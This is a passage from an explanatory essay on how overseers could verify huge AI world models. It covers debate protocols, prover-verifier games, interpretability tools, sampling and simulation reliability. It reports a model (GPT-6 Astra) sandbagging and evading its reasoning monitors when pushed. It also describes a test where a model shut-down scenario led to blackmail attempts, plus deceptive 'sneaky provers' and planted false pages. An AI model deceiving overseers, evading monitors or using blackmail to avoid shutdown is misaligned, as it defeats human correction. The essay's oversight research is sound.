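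That evidence is only as good as the critic's ability to find a flaw. The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into pieces so difficult that neither debater can tell which piece is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. If a 600-digit number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

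The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten more, and the critic guesses again. After nine guesses, the critic has about a one in a billion chance of still being in a range that contains the factor, and hundreds of splits remain. The judge sees a critic that can't find a flaw, which is also what the judge would see if the argument were true.

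Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose on its own in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. It could easily happen with a world model too. A system's argument for a plan might include a million separate claims about a city, and a critic that had seen similar plans fail might be confident that one claim was false without knowing which.

A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. This gives up much of debate's appeal for very long texts.

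### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely these are to be true, both individually and in combination. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims, states whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. If the prover is right about the direction, its reward grows with the size of the estimator's error. In the early rounds, the protocol measures this error against the estimator's own later estimates, and in the last round against a person's judgment.

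In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false, which makes the overall claim certainly false, and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim, and the estimate will be off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick, the error in the next round will be about 0.01, so it gains very little from a flaw it can't find.

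Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can hold its own against any dishonest prover with computation comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win, two conditions have to hold. It must know the correct answer to every smaller claim that might come up. The argument must also be stable, which means that small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each smaller answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

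P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a debater claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

Many arguments for safety are much less stable. For example, an argument might need all 100 of its claims to be true. If exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then every claim has a 99 percent chance of being true, but the conclusion is certainly false. Here ρ is 100. An argument that a plan won't cause a catastrophe could easily have this form, because the plan is safe only if every part of it is.

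Stability matters more as the argument gets deeper. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With nine levels and a ρ of 4, this is about one-millionth of the largest possible reward in the last round. With a ρ of 100, it is 10⁻²⁰ of that reward, too small to detect in training. Splitting each claim into more parts would reduce the number of levels, but the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion.

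The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, even true ones. An overseer would lose some good plans, but an honest estimator could still defeat false arguments, which is how a safety method should fail. The theorem also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and training would have to find the strategies it describes. Three of the researchers found an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version's main theorem, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

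### Experiments with judges

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments on whether debate helps real judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) reported that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that language models rewarded only for being persuasive helped both people and weaker models judge correctly.

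These experiments mostly used questions about a short story, and the debaters supported their claims with verified quotations from it. Kirchner and colleagues consider the setting somewhat artificial because the debaters' advantage comes from privileged information, not greater ability. But an overseer of a billion-page world model would also be judging claims about a text they hadn't read. Verified quotations would give the overseer evidence that doesn't require trusting either debater, but only if the model is written in readable passages, since weights contain no passages to quote. Debaters can also find every relevant line in a short story, but they may not be able to do so in a billion pages.

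### Training solutions to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues studied a setting in which one model really is more capable than the model checking it. They trained language models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it began solving the same problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

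The researchers then trained the model in a prover-verifier game. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a helpful prover and with incorrect ones when it plays a sneaky prover. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on examples that include the sneaky prover's latest solutions.

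Over several rounds, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. But it was less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Developers might avoid this tax by letting a model reason in any form and then having it write a separate, readable proof that its answer is correct.

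Encouragingly, training against a small model also helped people, who took no part in the game. But the verifier's size mattered. The method worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were hard for people to judge.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its mistakes became more subtle, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, though the researchers warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. The method also relied on problems with known answers, and an overseer would have those answers for past floods but not for new technologies.

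### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can search this text for signs of dishonesty. The text has recently become less reliable for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of the decline in monitorability as "a substantial decrease".

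When researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and believes evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This suggests Astra behaved better if the monitor was equally good at catching both models, but some of the difference could come from Astra revealing less if the monitor relied on their written reasoning.

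Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which sends a network's activity through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation happens before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping written reasoning monitorable.

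### Describing a network's activity in words

OpenAI concludes that people will need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. One option is to translate the model's internal activity into words. The simplest translations are automatic labels that describe what activates each neuron, like the ones Korznikov and colleagues tested on new passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that does well on one set of texts may fail on another.

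Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about a network's activity. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they use questions whose answers are known from the text the network was reading. That makes the answers easy to grade, but it brings back ARC's problem. The trained model could learn to infer what the text probably said, answer from that, and still score well. An overseer couldn't judge from its accuracy on these questions how well it reports things nobody can check.

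Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, need no questions or answers for their main training. One language model, the verbalizer, turns a network's activity into an English description. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original activity. Training reduces the average of

‖h − h′‖²

where h is the list of numbers that records the activity and h′ is the reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important about the activity, the reconstruction should suffer.

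The descriptions can reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One task was to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English.

In a 2026 study, a model answered each question in 32 phrasings, using either the text itself or descriptions of its own activity at four to eight points in the text. For almost every phrasing, it answered more accurately from the descriptions.

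But *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions also contain verifiably false claims about the text a network is processing, and that further training doesn't make these claims less frequent. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also included more unsupported details.

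A description can contain false details because training rewards a good reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. If a network is processing text about a Swedish sailor, a description that mentions a Norwegian fisherman might still allow its activity to be reconstructed almost correctly. An overseer who reads that description can't tell which details to believe. Chen proposes training the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, on the whole range of activity that fits a description instead of a single reconstruction. In tests on three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

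Another way to test a description is to change the activity and see whether the description changes with it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for concepts that take more than one token to name. It keeps the list of candidate concepts fixed, swaps in the activity from a different text, and checks whether their ranking changes.

### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper tool that produces a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a network, the researchers calculate how a small change in activity would affect the activity of the final layer, from which the network chooses its words. They average this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

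J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then applying the network's usual last step gives a score to every word in the network's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activity makes the model most disposed to say, now or later.

To test whether the model uses the concepts on the list, the researchers changed them. When they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the component of the model's activity for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

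A harder test used the same swap for several different questions. For example, replacing France with China should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. The failure rate isn't quite the lens's error rate, because a swap can fail even when the list is right. The researchers also couldn't make sense of some lists, and they haven't systematically measured how often this happens.

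A concept can also appear on the list without affecting what the model does. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was on the list whether the researchers asked it to name the language or to continue the passage. Swapping Spanish for French changed the language the model named, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The list can omit information that the model uses. The model broke lines of text in the right places, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared on the list until the researchers asked a question that depended on the count.

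The lens never captured more than 10 percent of the total variation in the activity. The captured part seems to matter most when a model reports something or reasons through several steps, and much less for routine processing. Much of what a world model contains might be in the remaining 90 percent or more.

The lens can still give useful warnings that an overseer would miss by judging a model only by its behavior. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the list included words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. When the researchers removed the concepts related to fakery and testing, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

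The researchers point out that the list also doesn't show how the model relates the words on it, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". An overseer who asked about a plan and saw "river", "poison" and "safe" wouldn't know whether the plan would poison the river or make it safe.

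## How much of a model has to be read

An overseer who can't fully trust a machine's summaries and answers will want to read some of the world model directly. To keep that reading manageable, people could build a model that covers less of the world, read only the modules that bear on a decision, or read pages at random.

### Models that cover less of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model in guaranteed safe AI, which relies on proofs about a system's effects, doesn't have to be complete. The detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where people will use the system. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and can leave out the rest. Where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possible effects rather than too few.

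Engineers already argue that systems are safe without describing everything around them. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) gives the example of steam locomotives, which very rarely leave their rails, so an argument that one is safe can leave out streets, fields and beaches. Similarly, a cryptographer can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without predicting what its users will do.

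Critics object that a model used to check a very capable AI would need to be about as capable as the AI. Defenders reply that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, and only for the outputs the AI might produce. For example, a program that contains just the rules of chess can't play well, but people could use it to prove that a chess AI won't lose within ten moves. If a machine had learned those rules from recorded games, people could also compare the predictions of the learned rules with each real move and stop the AI at the first mismatch.

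The critics answer that a variable in the specification can depend on almost anything. Whether a new pesticide harms people might depend on how it affects insects, what farmers plant afterward and what happens to food prices. So how much a narrow specification helps depends on what it covers. "The AI never copies itself to another computer" requires facts about hardware and networks, while "the AI never causes anyone serious harm" could require most of what people know.

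A coarse model can be useful where a detailed one would be wrong. Nobody could guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. An overseer who only needs to know whether people can leave doesn't need the floor plan.

### The human social world

Worden argues that a world model for AI safety must include people, because AI can do as much harm in the human social world as in the physical one. His example is a chatbot whose users believe it has feelings. A world model used to prevent harmful replies would have to predict what users will think of those replies and recognize when a user is in a dangerous state of mind.

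Worden doubts that existing theories are good enough for this. Physicists can state fairly precisely where a theory applies, as with Newton's laws at speeds far below that of light. A good physical theory also explains a great deal of data with a few assumptions, and usually makes predictions. Worden thinks theories of society do none of these things well. If he is right, the social part of a world model would probably be both long and unreliable, because a few general rules couldn't replace many special cases.

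One remedy he considers is to give the model wide ranges of uncertainty, which would make overseers more cautious. Suppose they reject any plan with more than a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm, and the model can only narrow the chance to between 0.01 and 5 percent. They would have to reject the plan even if the true figure was 0.01 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing standards within one system, with rigorous models of its sensors and machinery and weaker ones of its dealings with people. This would shorten the rigorous part, but the guarantee would still be weak wherever the specification depended on what people do.

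### Reading one module at a time

Ruthenis hopes people will only have to read the modules relevant to a decision, in which case they could cope with a much larger model. They can read a module by itself if the rest of the model affects it only through a short list of inputs and they know what values those inputs can take.

Suppose a module about a flood barrier calculates the water level in meters as

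level = river flow / 400 + tide

where the flow is in cubic meters per second. According to the module, the flow never exceeds 1,000 and the tide never exceeds 2 meters. The water then reaches at most 4.5 meters, and the barrier is 5 meters high. A reader who checks the calculation will find nothing wrong with it.

Now suppose a distant page about electricity prices contains another rule. When power is expensive, the owner of an upstream dam releases an extra 400 cubic meters of water per second. The flow can then reach 1,400 and the water 5.5 meters, which is higher than the barrier. The limit of 1,000 is wrong, but nobody could tell from the barrier module alone.

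A careful reader could trace each input back to its source, but the number of pages grows quickly. If every page depends on three others, following all of them for ten steps could add 88,572 pages, or about a year and a half of reading. With a thousand dependencies per page, three steps could reach a billion pages.

A better solution for a formal model is to have a program check the limits. The barrier module would include the condition that the flow is at most 1,000, and the program would look for any combination of rules elsewhere in the model that could produce more, which would lead it to the dam. People would then need to read only the module and its conditions. But if the machine that wrote the model had left out the dam owner's habit, the check would pass and the barrier could still fail.

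Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about ordinary software. Julian Newman claims that well-designed software isn't opaque, because its modular structure helps people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply that good design also creates opacity, because it lets a programmer use a module without seeing the internal details that the computer depends on. Both points seem right. Hiding details lets people read one module at a time, and it does no harm as long as the hidden parts meet the declared conditions.

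Physics is well suited to this kind of reading. An engineer can ignore individual molecules because they affect the flow of water almost entirely through a few quantities, such as density and viscosity. The dam owner's decision cannot be summarized by a few quantities in this way.

### Reading random pages

If a fraction f of the pages are faulty and someone reads n pages chosen at random, then

P(at least one faulty page) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

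For a billion pages of 500 words, read at the average speed used earlier, the results are:

| Faulty pages in the model | Pages read | Chance of finding a fault | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 95% | 105 hours |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 105 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 95% | 53 reader-years |
| 1 | 1 million | 0.1% | 17.5 reader-years |
| 1 | 950 million | 95% | 16,600 reader-years |

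These figures are for readers who recognize every fault they see. Readers who miss half would need to read about twice as many pages in the first three rows to have the same chance of finding a fault. If only one page is faulty, they could read the whole model and still have only a 50 percent chance of finding the fault.

Worden claims that a sample can establish even less. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he says, people know only that it works in those 120 cases. That is too pessimistic if the tests are random, because 120 correct answers would make us about 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of the entries are wrong. But he is right that the tests can't show that any particular untested entry is correct. Someone who knew the rule behind the table could prove that every answer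 is correct.

Reading a sample may well reveal an honest author's mistakes, but an adversarial author can choose how many false pages to plant. Each one increases the risk of discovery, so the author has a reason to plant only as many as the harmful plan requires, which may be just one. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model contains one planted page. After reading a million random pages and finding nothing, the overseer should still think the chance is about 9.99 percent.

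Rare accidental mistakes can be dangerous for a similar reason. If an AI searches through millions of plans for one that the verifier will accept, it may find a plan that passes only because of a faulty page. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a determined search can be much better than planned testing at finding flaws. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

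Overseers can do better by choosing the most important pages to read. If the verifier records which parts of the model its proof uses, people can read all of those parts. If a proof uses 10,000 pages, reading them would take one person about 350 hours, and any planted falsehood that the proof relied on would be in those pages. An omission wouldn't be on any page, so reviewers would also have to ask what was missing, as with the windows in the heated room.

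### Cyc's millions of assertions

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense, is an early example of a very large world model written in readable pieces. Lenat (1995) lists some of its assertions in plain English, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that if someone cuts a table in half, neither half is a table. According to his article *CYC*, a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about five axioms an hour.

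Cyc later grew to between 24 and 30 million assertions. If an average assertion takes 12 words to express, one person could read 30 million of them in less than 13 years, or a team of 13 in one year. Building Cyc took far longer, with estimates of the total labor ranging from over 1,000 to about 2,000 person-years. At 15,000 assertions per person-year, writing a billion pages of such text by hand would take nearly three million person-years, so machines would have to write a model of that size.

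The results were modest for such a large investment. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company behind Cyc was by then working with banks and other financial firms. Cyc contained a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, and it had flagged one possible case of insider dealing after an organizational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier.

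An overseer could read that rule and decide how much weight to give it, which is an advantage over a neural network that only produces a suspicion score. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually learn by reading on its own, but the company still had to interview experts and study documents for each new use. Cyc is therefore good evidence that people can keep individual entries readable in a model with tens of millions of them, but not that such a model will predict well across many subjects.

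### Simulations that nobody can follow step by step

Scientists more often rely on simulations, programs that calculate how a system such as the climate changes over time. People can read a simulation's code, but they can't follow the whole calculation. The thermostat's temperature rule fits on one line, but predicting a century of temperatures in ten-minute steps would require applying it about 5.3 million times. A climate simulation calculates many quantities at many places for every step.

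Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything in the process that is relevant to justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this. He considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for even a group to reproduce or understand in practice.

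People could therefore read an entire world model without understanding its predictions. Even seeing every step of a calculation might not help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asked how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in the mountain of computer tape it would produce.

Other philosophers have revised this account. Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, which depends on how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. This is more useful to an overseer, who may have to choose between two models, both too large to follow completely. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from human limitations. If so, hiring more readers or training them better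 wouldn't remove it.

### Reliability instead of transparency

Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation if it is a reliable process, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. It builds on the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and the person drinking it doesn't have to know how the machine works.

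People still need reasons to think a simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- agreement between simulations that researchers built in different ways
- the past successes and failures of the methods
- the knowledge of experts

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this view to machine learning and says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a 2016 case in which two computer scientists used over 1,850 ID photographs to develop a neural network for identifying criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. Durán argues that this score doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because facial features alone are no basis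 for such a belief.

He also thinks that examining the network's inner workings wouldn't justify using it. That may be true, but it could supply a reason to reject the network. For example, anyone who discovered that the network had learned to detect smiles would stop using it to identify criminals. Durán acknowledges in a note that a supporter of explanation methods could make a similar argument. People can easily reject this network because they already know that a face isn't evidence of a crime. They would have no such knowledge about an unfamiliar concept in a machine's model of biology.

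The second source, agreement between simulations, also has a weakness. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into areas connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second showed 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected. Durán and Formanek take this agreement as a good reason to believe the predicted timing. But the simulations used the same starting conditions, and agreement can't reveal an error that both share. Two world models written by the same machine could have many more errors in common.

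Durán and Formanek accept that each source of reliability must itself be reliable. They admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

### Decisions without a record

Climate science is a useful test of this view because researchers have too little data to check the simulations thoroughly. Durán and Formanek say the justification for such simulations therefore comes largely from expert knowledge. Experts help choose a simulation's theories and assumptions, and they judge whether its results are plausible.

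This makes climate simulations a poor precedent for relying on a model that nobody can read. Climate scientists can examine a simulation's assumptions because people wrote them down. If an unreadable world model predicted the effects of a chemical that nobody had released into the atmosphere, it would have no track record with such chemicals, and experts would have no written assumptions to judge. Agreement with other models would help only if those models were unlikely to share its errors.

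A good record can also stop being relevant when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident, its failure rate on similar roads is probably low. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

The model may also change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, warns that even a small update can greatly change how a machine learning system behaves. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receive different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily better. A machine that kept revising its world model would have the same problem, because each revision could make its earlier successes less relevant.

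Hatherley adds that a system may have no single level of reliability. A diagnostic system might do better than doctors across the whole population but worse for patients with a particular disease, and people may have no obvious reason to prefer either comparison. Similarly, an overseer judging a flood plan could get three different estimates of the model's reliability from its record on all rivers, on this river and on extreme floods.

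How much an overseer has to read therefore depends partly on the decision. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand could build up a record of thousands of forecasts in a few years, and people might reasonably use the model without reading it, as long as they kept checking its forecasts and had backup power. Before the first release of a new chemical into the atmosphere, they would have good reason to read every assumption behind the safety verdict, even if that meant 10,000 pages.
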